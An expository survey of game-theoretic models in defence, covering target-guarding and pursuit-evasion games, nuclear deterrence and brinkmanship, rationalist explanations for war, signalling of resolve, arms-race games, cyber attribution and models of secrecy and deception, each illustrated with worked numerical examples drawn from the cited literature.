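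The barrier is equally simple. The defender can keep the attacker off the target if it starts closer to it than the attacker does, but if it starts further away, the attacker gets there first. *Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set* (Lee and Bakolas, 2021) extends the analysis from a point to a convex area, meaning one without dents or holes.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

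| Change | Closest approach (km) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39 |
| Defender starts one minute late | 0.70 |
| Defender starts two minutes late | 0 |
| Defender runs to the target first, then at the attacker | 1.00 |
| Defender is 20 per cent faster | 1.97 |
| A second defender starts at (0, −4) | 1.67 |

A one-minute delay halves the distance in an engagement that lasts about five minutes. With a faster defender, the boundary changes from a line to an Apollonius circle, the set of points whose distances from the two players have a fixed ratio. *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (2015) uses such a circle for the possible meeting points.

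A faster attacker is harder to stop. If it is at least one and a half times as fast as the defender, it can run straight to the target and arrive no later than the defender. Even with a smaller advantage, it can turn away before meeting the defender and approach from another side. The geometry still shows who can reach each point first, but it no longer guarantees an interception.

### Missiles and the aircraft they chase

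In a related game, the target can move. Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2015), in *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game*, study an aircraft that flees from a missile while a friendly missile tries to intercept its pursuer. The two missiles are equally fast, and the aircraft is slower. If the aircraft starts nearer to the attacking missile, it has to cross the line equidistant from the two missiles before the attacker catches it. It can do this only if its speed, as a fraction of the missiles' speed, is greater than

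(distance from aircraft to defender − distance from aircraft to attacker) / distance between the missiles.

If the missiles are 10 kilometres apart and the aircraft is 8 kilometres from the defender and 5 from the attacker, the aircraft would need to fly at more than 0.3 times the missiles' speed. That is more than 270 metres a second if the missiles fly at 900.

Ho and colleagues describe two extensions. In one, the defending missile only has to come within a set distance of the attacker, and the solution works even if the attacker's guidance rule is unknown. In the other, a second defending missile makes it easier for the aircraft to escape. They also describe the reverse problem, in which one defender has to catch two aircraft in turn, as far from a coastline as possible. Lee and Bakolas note that border-defence games with several players can contain positions with more than one best strategy.

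This geometry assumes that players can turn instantly, which real missiles cannot do. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second that can accelerate sideways at 30 times gravity has a minimum turning radius of about 2.8 kilometres. For an aircraft travelling at 300 metres a second that can accelerate sideways at eight times gravity, the minimum is about 1.1 kilometres. The slower player can therefore sometimes escape by turning sharply at the last moment. *Differential Game Theory* discusses Isaacs's best-known example of this, the "homicidal chauffeur", in which a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a nimble pedestrian.

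Most homing missiles use proportional navigation rather than the solution to a game. This rule turns the missile in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is rotating. If that direction stays constant while the range shrinks, the two will collide. *Aircraft Missile Avoidance* compares the starting positions from which a missile can force a hit under optimal play with those from which it can under proportional navigation. Optimal play can force a hit from every position where proportional navigation can, and possibly from others. A pilot who assumes an optimal missile may therefore give up a position from which escape is possible.

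Designers can also derive a guidance rule from a game with linear equations and a quadratic cost, which has an exact solution. Ho and colleagues describe work by Faruqi that uses such a cost, combining the distance between missile and target with the steering effort of each. But because the cost penalizes hard turns without setting a limit on them, the calculated command can exceed what the missile can do.

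O'Neill judged in 1990 that pursuit theory had worked better for interceptors and manoeuvring warheads than for dogfights. Interceptors accelerate so hard, and their engagements are so short, that simple equations of motion describe them fairly well. In a dogfight, the aircraft make complete turns and the evader tries to become the pursuer, and analysts had solved only parts of such fights. Ho and colleagues describe a later simulation of two uncrewed aircraft that repeatedly plan a short time ahead against the opponent's best reply. In one run, the pursuer got within range directly behind its target but at a poor angle, and the target escaped.

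### When the pursuer sees late or badly

A delay between seeing and acting changes which strategies work. O'Neill describes a ship that moves back and forth along a line while a bomber aims at where it will be when the bomb lands. Suppose the ship can travel at 15 metres a second in either direction, and the bomb takes 30 seconds to fall and destroys anything within 45 metres. If the ship knows when the bomb is released, it can be anywhere in a 900-metre stretch when the bomb lands, and the bomb covers 90 metres of that. If both sides choose at random, the bomber hits one time in ten. If the ship does not know when the bomb is released, it has to be unpredictable at every moment, and that game is much harder to solve.

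A ballistic missile may have to evade expected interceptors without information about the direction they will come from. Shinar and Shima, whose work Ho and colleagues describe, conclude that it should make a small number of rapid, random changes between manoeuvres. A fixed manoeuvre would let the interceptor predict its path.

The pursuer's sensor can also follow the wrong target. In the Second World War, Germany's T-5 torpedo steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The Allies responded by towing louder noisemakers behind their ships. Morse and Kimball report that no destroyer towing one as instructed was hit, although German submarines fired many acoustic torpedoes at such ships. A model that assumed the torpedo could always detect the ship's exact position would have left out this defence.

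Tracking raises a milder form of the same difficulty. The standard Kalman filter estimates a target's position using a model in which disturbances are random. Gu and colleagues, in another study reviewed by Ho and colleagues, instead assume that the target is trying to make the error as large as possible, and design a filter that limits the worst error. In their simulation of an evasive target, the Kalman filter's errors grew without limit, while the new filter tracked the target much better. The simulation used the kind of target the new filter was designed for, so it does not show which filter would be better at tracking ordinary traffic.

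Parras and colleagues model an uncrewed aircraft that moves to protect its radio communications from a jammer whose position is uncertain. The aircraft has to estimate how far away the jammer is while trying to avoid it.

*Mutual Support by Sensor-Attacker Team for a Passive Target* (2025) divides the pursuer's job between two vehicles. A sensor tries to keep a fleeing target within a fixed range, while an attacker heads for a point on its Apollonius circle with the target. An interception counts only if the target is still within the sensor's range. Suppose the target is 3 kilometres inside the edge of that range and moves away from the sensor at 100 metres a second. It will leave the range in 30 seconds. An attacker 4 kilometres behind the target that closes at 150 metres a second reaches it in about 27 seconds, but one that closes at 120 metres a second needs about 33 seconds and arrives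 too late.

More vehicles, realistic turns and noisy sensors add state variables, and exact methods soon become impractical. Designers can instead train a strategy through simulated play, but training does not by itself locate the barrier between positions where the pursuer can force capture and positions where the evader can escape. So they still have to find the positions from which the strategy fails.

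## Deterring an attack and managing a crisis

Patrols and interceptors stop an attack the enemy has already decided to make. Deterrence works earlier, by threatening a punishment that would make attacking a bad choice. The threat works only if the enemy thinks the defender may carry it out. But once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat may hurt the defender more than it helps. For example, a government that responded to the loss of an ally's province with a nuclear strike could provoke one against its own cities.

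### How credible a threat has to be

Suppose a challenger gains 4 if it attacks and nobody responds, loses 10 if the defender punishes it, and gets 0 if it does not attack. If it puts the chance of punishment at p, it values an attack at

4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p.

This is negative once p exceeds 4/14, or about 29 per cent. A threat can therefore deter a challenger who thinks the defender will probably not carry it out.

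A harsher threat can deter with less credibility. If the challenger would lose 96 from being punished, any chance of punishment above 4 per cent is enough to deter it. But harsher punishments usually hurt the defender more as well, which makes the threat to use them harder to believe. A 40 per cent chance of losing 10 would deter this challenger, but a 3 per cent chance of losing 96 would not.

The challenger also considers what will happen if it holds back. If it expects a 30 per cent chance of punishment even then, restraint is worth −3, and the chance of punishment after an attack must exceed 50 per cent to deter it. Roger Myerson's *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* (2007), as summarized by the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, makes the related point that a great power's use of force can become counterproductive when it has no clear limits that other countries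 can recognize.

In the simplest game models, p can only be 0 or 1. As O'Neill notes, the defender in those models carries out the threat if doing so is in its interests, and the challenger knows whether it is. To get a value in between, the modeller has to make the challenger unsure of the defender's payoffs or give the defender only partial control over the final outcome.

### Threats that leave something to chance

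Thomas Schelling suggested two ways for a state to exert pressure when all-out nuclear war would destroy both sides. One is a series of small escalations that each hurt both sides a little more. O'Neill traces American plans for limited nuclear options to this idea. The other is what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the state takes a step, such as entering a limited war, that could lead to disaster without anyone choosing it. Both sides then share a risk that grows as they go further, like climbers roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards a cliff.

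Suppose a challenger values the disputed prize at 4 and nuclear war at −96. It would not believe a threat from the other side to start that war deliberately. But if pressing on carries a 5 per cent risk of war, the challenger's expected payoff is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 96 = −1, even if the other side gives in whenever war is avoided. The challenger therefore does better to stop.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. If it gets w from prevailing, b from backing down and d from disaster, its resolve is

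R = (w − b) / (w − d).

With the numbers above, R is 4/100. If backing down would also lower the challenger's payoff by 4, R rises to 8/100. Resolve therefore depends on the stakes, so two states with equally destructive arsenals can differ in resolve.

The idea requires a government to create a risk that it does not fully control, and to keep that risk small. O'Neill doubts that anyone could do this. Powell acknowledges that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could get out of control in this way, but says that later research on accidents and on the command of nuclear forces has provided much of that evidence.

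### Brinkmanship when resolve is unknown

Powell turned Schelling's idea into a series of games, beginning with *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987). Two states take turns either backing down or staying in the crisis and raising the risk of disaster. The crisis ends when one backs down or disaster strikes. Each state knows its own resolve but not the other's, and raises its estimate of the other's resolve when the other stays in.

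A crisis arises only if the states are uncertain which of them is more resolute. If both knew, the less resolute state would give way before running any risk, because the other would always go further. Suppose a challenger gains 4 if the defender yields at once. If the defender stands firm, the challenger has a 2 per cent risk of losing 96 and otherwise withdraws with a loss of 1. Its expected payoff against a firm defender is then 0.02 × (−96) + 0.98 × (−1) = −2.9. The challenge is worthwhile if the probability that the defender will yield is above 2.9/6.9, or about 42 per cent.

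In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) found that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and can lower its expected payoff. Powell also found that reducing misperception may destabilize a crisis. A planner therefore cannot assume that a stronger will or better information about the enemy makes a crisis safer.

Powell's 2003 article applies the theory to missile defence. A state that expects to lose less in a nuclear attack will press harder in a crisis. In the example, if a defence cut the expected loss from a launch by half, to 48, the challenger would accept a launch risk of up to 4/52, or 7.7 per cent, instead of 4 per cent. Powell concludes that an American missile defence would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States unless it were extremely effective.

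*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) studies the Cuban missile crisis using a related model in which both sides can escalate.

### Adding conventional forces

Early brinkmanship models gave the military balance almost no role. Schram and Kenkel (2024) call them "contests of nerves" and argue that outcomes also depend on the two sides' capabilities. In Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force brings more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

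*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a game in which a defender chooses its conventional forces, a challenger decides whether to act, and the defender then decides whether to fight. Neither side would start a nuclear war deliberately, but a conventional war could become nuclear by accident. The key assumption is that wars between evenly matched forces last longer, which leaves more time for accidents.

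Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, which measures its forces. Let v be the value of the territory to a side, c its cost of fighting per unit of time, N its loss in a nuclear war, n the rate at which fighting turns nuclear and α the speed at which conventional wars end. To deter, the defender must be willing to fight, which requires

p ≥ 1 − αv/(c + nN) with the defender's v, c and N,

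and the challenger must find fighting unattractive, which requires

p ≥ αv/(c + nN) with the challenger's.

The table covers the case where both sides have the same values, with α = 1 and c = 20, and nN is 4 when there is a nuclear risk.

| Value of the territory | Nuclear risk | Defender willing to fight from | Challenger unwilling to fight from | Forces needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
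| 12 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | No | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The nuclear risk helps deter the challenger from attacking the more valuable territory, so the defender needs fewer troops to protect it. It is doubtful whether the defender would fight for the less valuable territory, and the nuclear risk increases that doubt, so the defender needs more troops there. Schram uses this to explain why the Eisenhower administration found it hard to replace conventional forces with nuclear weapons.

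Because short wars carry less nuclear risk, the model also implies that nuclear-armed states may use overwhelming force. Schram gives the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956 as an example. The case fits, but a government that did not fear nuclear war would also have wanted a quick victory. The model does not apply to the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear risk arose without a conventional war.

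*Threading the Needle* (2025) proposes a rival explanation of how states coerce nuclear-armed opponents. In this account, a threat works partly because the challenger has a conventional option that can succeed without escalating the conflict further than the challenger wants. The threatened state then has reason to fear the limited operation itself, as well as the nuclear war that might follow.

### Perfect deterrence theory

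Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour developed a different theory, in which war can be a deliberate choice. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* starts from a flaw in using Chicken to model nuclear rivalry. In Chicken, each side does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to yield should stand firm. To explain peace, a theorist has to assume that each side would act rationally when giving in to a threat but irrationally when carrying one out.

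This criticism is strong against threats of deliberate war but weaker against Powell's models, in which a state only has to choose a risk worth running.

One of the theory's basic games has a challenger that wants to change the status quo and a defender that is satisfied with it. The challenger makes a demand or does nothing. If it makes a demand, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or holds firm, and holding firm leads to conflict. The defender's threat is credible if the defender prefers conflict to conceding, and capable if the challenger prefers the status quo to conflict.

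| Who prefers conflict to giving way | Challenger's preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Conflict over the status quo | Conflict |
| Both | Status quo over conflict | Status quo |
| Only the challenger | Status quo over conflict | Defender concedes |
| Neither | Status quo over conflict | Status quo |

The modeller finds each outcome by working backwards from the last move. In the bottom row, the challenger would back down at the end, so the defender can safely resist. The challenger foresees a humiliating retreat and makes no demand, so deterrence succeeds even though the defender would rather concede than fight. In the third row, the defender has the same preference, but the challenger would hold firm, so the defender concedes. The modeller therefore can't tell the two cases apart by looking only at the defender's threat.

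A capable threat is therefore necessary for deterrence, but not sufficient. Increasing the harm a conflict would cause helps until the threat becomes capable. Beyond a second, higher threshold, further increases do not help and can make an ally harder to protect by weakening the defender's willingness to fight. Zagare concludes that the theory supports keeping only enough weapons to deter, rather than building an "overkill" capability.

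The main assumption is that both sides choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. In the table, each side is also assumed to know the other's preferences. Zagare reports that when they do not, a peaceful equilibrium always exists, but usually alongside others, some of which allow war. In that case, the theory can explain why deterrence might fail but cannot predict whether it will.

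### Why states fail to reach a bargain

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and they could agree on its likely result beforehand. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon shows that such bargains exist under very broad conditions, and identifies two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach one.

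The first reason is private information. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B either accepts or rejects by going to war. A does not know whether war would cost B 5 or 25. B would accept a demand for 65 in either case, but would accept a demand for 85 only if its cost is 25. If A thinks the higher cost is 60 per cent likely, demanding 85 gives it an expected 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 71, which is more than the certain 65. A therefore demands 85, and war follows 40 per cent of the time. B cannot prevent war by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

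The second reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose the territory yields 50 this year and 50 next year, and a war costs each side 5. If A attacks now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning and holding the territory for both years, so it expects 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. B is growing stronger, and by next year A's chance of winning will be only 0.3. B could then expect 0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30 from fighting, so it would leave A no more than 20. Even if B gives up everything this year, A gets at most 50 + 20 = 70 from peace, so it attacks now. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 80 per cent in both years to a war, but B would not keep it. If A's chance next year were 0.5, A could get up to 80 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

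Fearon also allowed that states might go to war over a prize they cannot divide. Powell (2006) argues that a peaceful bargain is available even then. The states could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser would have to accept the result. Powell concludes that first-strike advantages and disputes over territory that affects future strength are commitment problems as well, and that large, rapid shifts in power underlie them.

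The theory assumes that each state can weigh war against a settlement as a single decision-maker. It is also harder to apply to long wars. Fearon notes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they did not believe they could enforce a deal with Hitler. But many long conflicts end in negotiated settlements, and if a commitment problem prevented a deal for years, the theory would have to explain why it later stopped doing so.

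### Showing resolve

If doubts about a government's resolve can lead to war, the government has a reason to demonstrate it. But weak governments have the most to gain from looking tough, so observers might read a show of force as a sign of weakness. Barry Nalebuff's model of reputation, as O'Neill describes it, formalizes this problem.

A government is the only player that makes a choice. It decides whether to act, for example by sending ships to a distant crisis. Acting brings a known benefit x and has a cost c that only the government knows. Observers initially think c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and they update their estimate after seeing whether the government acts. If their new estimate is C, the government gets a reputation worth a(1 − C).

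O'Neill uses x = 1/4 and a = 1/2. In one equilibrium, governments with a cost c below 1/2 act and the others do not. Observers then estimate a cost of 1/4 for those that act and 3/4 for those that do not. Acting improves a government's reputation by 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1/4 and brings the direct benefit of 1/4, so it is worthwhile exactly when c is below 1/2.

In another equilibrium, no government acts, because observers would take action as a sign of desperation and estimate the government's cost at 1. A government that acted would then get 1/4 − c and no benefit from reputation. If it stays out, observers estimate its cost at 1/2, which is worth 1/4 to the government, so no government gains by acting.

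O'Neill lists a third equilibrium in which every government acts because observers would assume that a government that stayed out had a cost of 1. This is not an equilibrium with these numbers, because acting would bring 1/4 − c + 1/4, which is negative for any government with a cost above 1/2, while staying out would bring 0. Reputation would have to be worth three times as much (a = 3/2) for every government to act.

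Refinements are extra conditions on what observers may believe after a move that nobody was expected to make. One refinement rules out the equilibrium in which nobody acts. Even with the best possible reputation, a government with cost c would get at most 1/4 − c + 1/2 from acting, compared with 1/4 from staying out. A government with a cost above 1/2 would therefore lose by acting, and observers who see action should estimate a cost of no more than 1/2. They already estimate 1/2 for a government that stays out, so acting cannot harm a government's reputation, and any government with a cost below 1/4 should act for the direct benefit alone.

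The refinement removes an implausible belief, but whether foreign governments reason this way is an empirical question. O'Neill notes that few researchers had checked how adversaries interpreted real signals. The findings of those who had, including Wallace Thies on American signalling in the Vietnam War, did not support the elaborate schemes that governments had used to show resolve.

Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows that even a private threat can convey information, because making one can change how other states see the sender's intentions, which is risky. A state that is not resolved enough may prefer not to take that risk. A resolved state may also stay silent for the same reason, and war can follow because the other side did not know of its resolve.

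Giving way does not always signal weakness. Treisman (2004) models a state with limited resources that faces several possible challengers. Fighting the first may improve its reputation but leave it too weak to deter the next. If even highly resolved states would appease, observers learn little about a state's resolve from seeing it appease.

### Arming and the fear of a first strike

Robert Jervis used the Stag Hunt game to model the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. Two states each choose whether to build a new weapon. The table gives one state's payoffs in this game and in two common alternatives, with 4 as its best outcome and 1 as its worst.

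| | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side arms | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side arms | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other side arms | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that the other side arms, and treat the payoffs as quantities. In the Stag Hunt, restraint has an expected payoff of 4 − 3q and arming has one of 3 − q, so restraint is better only when q is below 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, arming is always better. In Chicken, arming is better when q is below 1/2, because a state that expects the other to arm would rather not arm itself.

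The same policy can therefore succeed in one game and fail in another. Convincing evidence that the other side will not arm leads to restraint in the Stag Hunt, makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma and encourages arming in Chicken. A state that publicly commits to arming can win in Chicken but provokes the other side into arming in the Stag Hunt. Before recommending inspections or a display of strength, an analyst has to find out whether each government prefers mutual restraint or a lead in arms.

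The figure of 1/2, like the odds in a mixed strategy, depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their ranking. If being the only unarmed side were worth −10 instead of 1, restraint in the Stag Hunt would be best only if q were below 1/13. Technology can also change the payoffs. Jervis pointed out that a purely defensive weapon would end the dilemma, because a state could protect itself without threatening anyone. But most weapons are useful for both defence and attack.

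The Stag Hunt can also represent the temptation to strike first in a crisis. Schelling analysed a version in which each side fears that the other might attack irrationally. Suppose that striking first is worth between 3 and 4 to each government, with all values equally likely, and that each government knows only its own value. The other payoffs are those in the table. Each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack whatever happens.

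That fear leads any government that values a first strike at more than about 3.89 to attack. When each side allows for this, the chance of an attack rises to 20 per cent, which gives more governments a reason to strike. The chance then rises to about 33 per cent, then 53 per cent, until every government attacks. If no government valued a first strike at more than 3.8, the same initial fear would not lead any rational government to attack. Under these assumptions, a small reduction in the advantage of striking first can prevent the spiral.

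Restraint is harder with more than two powers. Suppose three states play the Stag Hunt, and one armed rival is as bad as two. If each rival arms independently with probability q, both hold back with probability (1 − q)². Restraint is best only if this probability exceeds 1/2, which requires q to be below about 29 per cent.

O'Neill describes two other ways to model several nuclear powers. In Herbert Scarf's model, each government assigns some of its weapons against each of the others, and Scarf found conditions under which a stable allocation of threats exists. Jerome Bracken and Martin Shubik examined the consequences of war for every possible coalition of nuclear powers, to see which would be tempted to strike first.

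### When the attacker may be misidentified

The models so far assume that the defender knows who attacked. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) point out in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that this is often false for cyberattacks. They cite Russian military hackers who used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

The game has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may be a false alarm, miss an attack or point to the wrong attacker, and chooses whom to punish. The defender benefits from punishing the actual attacker but loses on balance from punishing someone innocent.

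When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others are less likely to be blamed for an attack. Suppose the defender knows that one of two states attacked but has no other evidence, and punishes any state that it thinks is at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty. If each state takes 20 per cent of its opportunities to attack, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and the defender punishes both. If the first raises its rate to 60 per cent, the second is only 25 per cent likely to be guilty and escapes punishment, so it has a reason to attack more often too. A defender that concentrates on its most aggressive rival can miss this effect.

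Better attribution can make deterrence worse, even with a single attacker. In one of their examples, the attacker gains 1/3 from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender retaliates only if the attacker is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The table compares the defender's original evidence with an improved version that sometimes reveals a piece of code only this attacker uses.

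| | Original evidence | Improved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous signal after an attack | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Conclusive signal after an attack | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ambiguous signal when there was no attack | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Retaliation after an ambiguous signal | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of an attack | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With the improved evidence, an ambiguous signal is less suspicious, because a real attack might have left the code instead. The defender is therefore willing to retaliate after such a signal only if attacks are more common to begin with. The conclusive signal is too rare to deter the attacker by itself, so the probability of an attack rises from 1/4 to 1/3. As in O'Neill's model of arms control verification, the attacker attacks just often enough to keep the defender indifferent about acting on doubtful evidence.

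Other improvements always help in this model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without making the attacker harder to identify. The defender also gains by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. That policy should be harsher after some signals but may be milder after very ambiguous ones, because attacks become rarer and a larger share of those signals are false alarms.

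Baliga and colleagues set aside the original credibility problem by assuming that the defender would want to punish an attacker it had identified. They also assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) lets the defender send signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria, these signals deter the attacker even though it cannot verify them.

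### Objections from history and psychology

Historians of nuclear crises have found that leaders were very reluctant to take risks. Richard Betts and Marc Trachtenberg took this as evidence against brinkmanship, which they understood as a strategy of eagerly accepting risk. Powell replies that the model of brinkmanship does not require eagerness, and that a state stays in a crisis because backing down looks even worse. Trachtenberg's own account of the Cuban missile crisis fits Powell's description. He concludes that American officials accepted some risk of nuclear war and used it to influence Soviet choices.

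The reply shows that caution is consistent with the model, but it also makes the model hard to refute, because a government's level of resolve can explain either staying in a crisis or backing down. A stricter test would measure resolve before a crisis and check whether crises occur mainly when it is unclear which side has more resolve.

A second historical objection, which Zagare takes from Jervis, is that theories based on military power cannot explain why the United States has not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. Zagare answers by making satisfaction with the status quo part of the model. A state that prefers things as they are is not a challenger, however strong it is. This answer works only if the analyst can measure satisfaction without inferring it from the fact that the state did not attack.

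Psychologists object that leaders misread each other and act on emotion. Modellers reply that games can include both. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman showed how incomplete information about intentions can lead to a war that neither side wants. O'Neill built a model of escalation in NATO whose players act out of temporary anger and fear. These replies answer the charge that game theory needs calm, well-informed players, but they only partly answer the claim that leaders ignore evidence against their existing beliefs, because players in standard models of incomplete information revise their beliefs correctly.

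O'Neill also defends models whose predictions people do not follow. In the dollar auction, two people bid for a dollar and both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins it. In the rational solution, one makes a particular bid and the other gives up at once. In experiments, people keep raising their bids. O'Neill treats the solution as a baseline that shows which part of the behaviour needs another explanation. An analyst can use such a baseline to study escalation, but cannot rely on it to predict what an opponent will do.

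Some of the practical advice has less support than the mathematics. Schelling and others suggested that a state could win a crisis by visibly giving up control, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Zagare cites a study by Vesna Danilovic which found that a state's regional interests predicted whether its attempts to protect allies succeeded much better than coercive bargaining tactics did.

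## Modelling secrecy, deception and misperception

A government in a crisis has to estimate the other side's resolve. The defender of a site may not know what an attacker wants, and the attacker may not know what the site is worth or how well defended it is. In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi gave modellers a standard way to represent this uncertainty in a game.

### Types, priors and signals

The modeller lists the possible versions of a player, called types, which can differ in their payoffs, strength or knowledge. A player knows its own type, and the other side starts with a probability for each, called the prior. A signal is anything the other side observes that some types are more likely to produce than others. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new probability:

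probability of a type after a signal = prior × chance of the signal from that type / overall chance of the signal.

In equilibrium, each type makes its best reply to the average behaviour of the types it may be facing.

In the two-target game, one guard protects two sites worth 3 and 1 to the defender. Suppose the attacker knows how often the guard is at each site and may be one of two types. A raider values the sites as the defender does. A thief wants something stored at the less valuable site, so it values that site at 3 and the other at 1. The raider strikes the less valuable site only if the guard is at the other site at least 75% of the time, while the thief strikes it whenever the guard is at the other site more than 25% of the time.

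| Chance that the attacker is a raider | How often to guard the larger site | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The defender's best plan changes abruptly when the chance of a raider passes 1/4. Below that, the defender protects the lesser site from thieves and accepts heavy damage from an occasional raider.

Now suppose the prior chance of a raider is 0.2 and an informant identifies either type correctly 80 per cent of the time. A report of a raider raises that probability to 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, so the guard moves to the larger site three times in four. A report of a thief lowers it to about 0.06. The average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.49.

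If raiders can always convince the informant that they are thieves, a defender who knows this gains nothing from the reports and loses 0.65 on average, the same as with no informant. A defender who still trusts the reports loses 0.73 on average.

### Whether to reveal the defences

*On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* qualifies Bier's case for making defences public. It models disclosure as a game in which the defender moves first, and secrecy as one in which both sides move at the same time. It finds that an attacker's private information can limit the defender's advantage from moving first.

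The case for secrecy is stronger when the defender has private information that its defences would reveal. Suppose two buildings look alike, but one holds equipment worth 10 and the other equipment worth 2. Only the defender knows which is which. It has one guard, who stops half of all attacks on the guarded building. If the defender always guards the valuable building openly, the attacker strikes it anyway, and the expected loss is 5. If the defender bluffs by guarding the other building one time in four, the expected loss falls to 4. If it can hide the guard at the valuable building, the attacker has to choose at random, and the expected loss is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. Placing a convincing dummy guard at the other building would have the same effect.

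*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) builds on a one-period model by Zhuang and Bier. In the one-period model, when telling the truth costs no more than secrecy or lying, secrecy or deception can be strictly better for the defender only if the defender has private information, such as its costs, the value of its assets or how well its defences work. This holds whether or not the attacker also has private information.

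One example shows when a defender can deter an attack by lying. A target is worth 20 to both sides, and an attack costs the attacker 8. An attack succeeds with probability 1/3 against patrols and 1/2 against a fixed barrier, so patrols deter it and a barrier alone does not. Nine defenders in ten can use patrols at no extra cost. For the rest, patrols carry a political cost of 4. Claiming to have patrols when there is only a barrier costs the defender 2.

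| Choice of the defender who dislikes patrols | Cost of the choice | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, truthfully announced | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Patrols, truthfully announced | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Barrier, announced as patrols | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The attacker knows that some defenders lie. When it hears "patrols", it expects to gain 0.9 × 20/3 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 from an attack, which is less than the cost of 8, so it stays away. The lie would fail if more than 40 per cent of defenders were of the type that tells it. It would also be pointless if an attack cost less than 6.67, because patrols would not deter the attacker, or more than 10, because the barrier would be enough to deter it. The deception lasts only one period if the attacker learns the real defences after each period, and can continue otherwise.

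Zhuang and colleagues also report equilibria in which a strong defender keeps its defences secret to distinguish itself from a weak one. These equilibria are doubtful because secrecy costs both types the same. In one case, secrecy costs 1, and a weak defender that also kept its defences secret would avoid a later attack with an expected cost of 6. An attacker who understood this would not take secrecy as a sign of strength.

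Secrecy and deception are much rarer in their model than in practice. They suspect this is partly because the model assumes fully rational players. Vincent Crawford had already shown that lies can succeed in equilibrium, even when lying carries no penalty, if some players are not fully rational.

### Why concealment can unravel

Governments also have to decide whether to reveal their total strength. A government might exaggerate its arsenal to deter an enemy, or understate it to avoid provoking one or to keep the advantage of surprise. O'Neill describes a 1988 model by Joel Sobel in which two aggressive governments each know their own strength and can prove it to the other. Each decides whether to do so, then whether to attack or defend. If there is a war, the larger force wins, and losing is less harmful for a side that chose to defend.

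Suppose governments' military strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only governments above 60 reveal theirs. Observers will then expect a silent government to have a strength of about 30. A government with a strength of 59 would be more likely to face an attack if it looked that weak, so it reveals its strength too. That lowers the average among the silent governments, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal its strength. The process continues until almost every government has done so.

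Both governments might have preferred mutual secrecy, because for some payoffs the stronger one attacks once each knows the other's strength. But neither can choose secrecy alone, because the other would take its silence as a sign of weakness.

The argument requires that proof be credible and that giving it not harm the government. If showing a missile force also reveals where the enemy should aim, strong governments have a reason to stay silent. Suppose that each point of perceived strength adds 1 to a government's payoff and that proving its strength subtracts 10. Governments with a strength below 20 then conceal it. A government at 20 is indifferent, because proof gives it a payoff of 20 minus 10, and silence also gives it 10, the average strength of the governments that stay silent.

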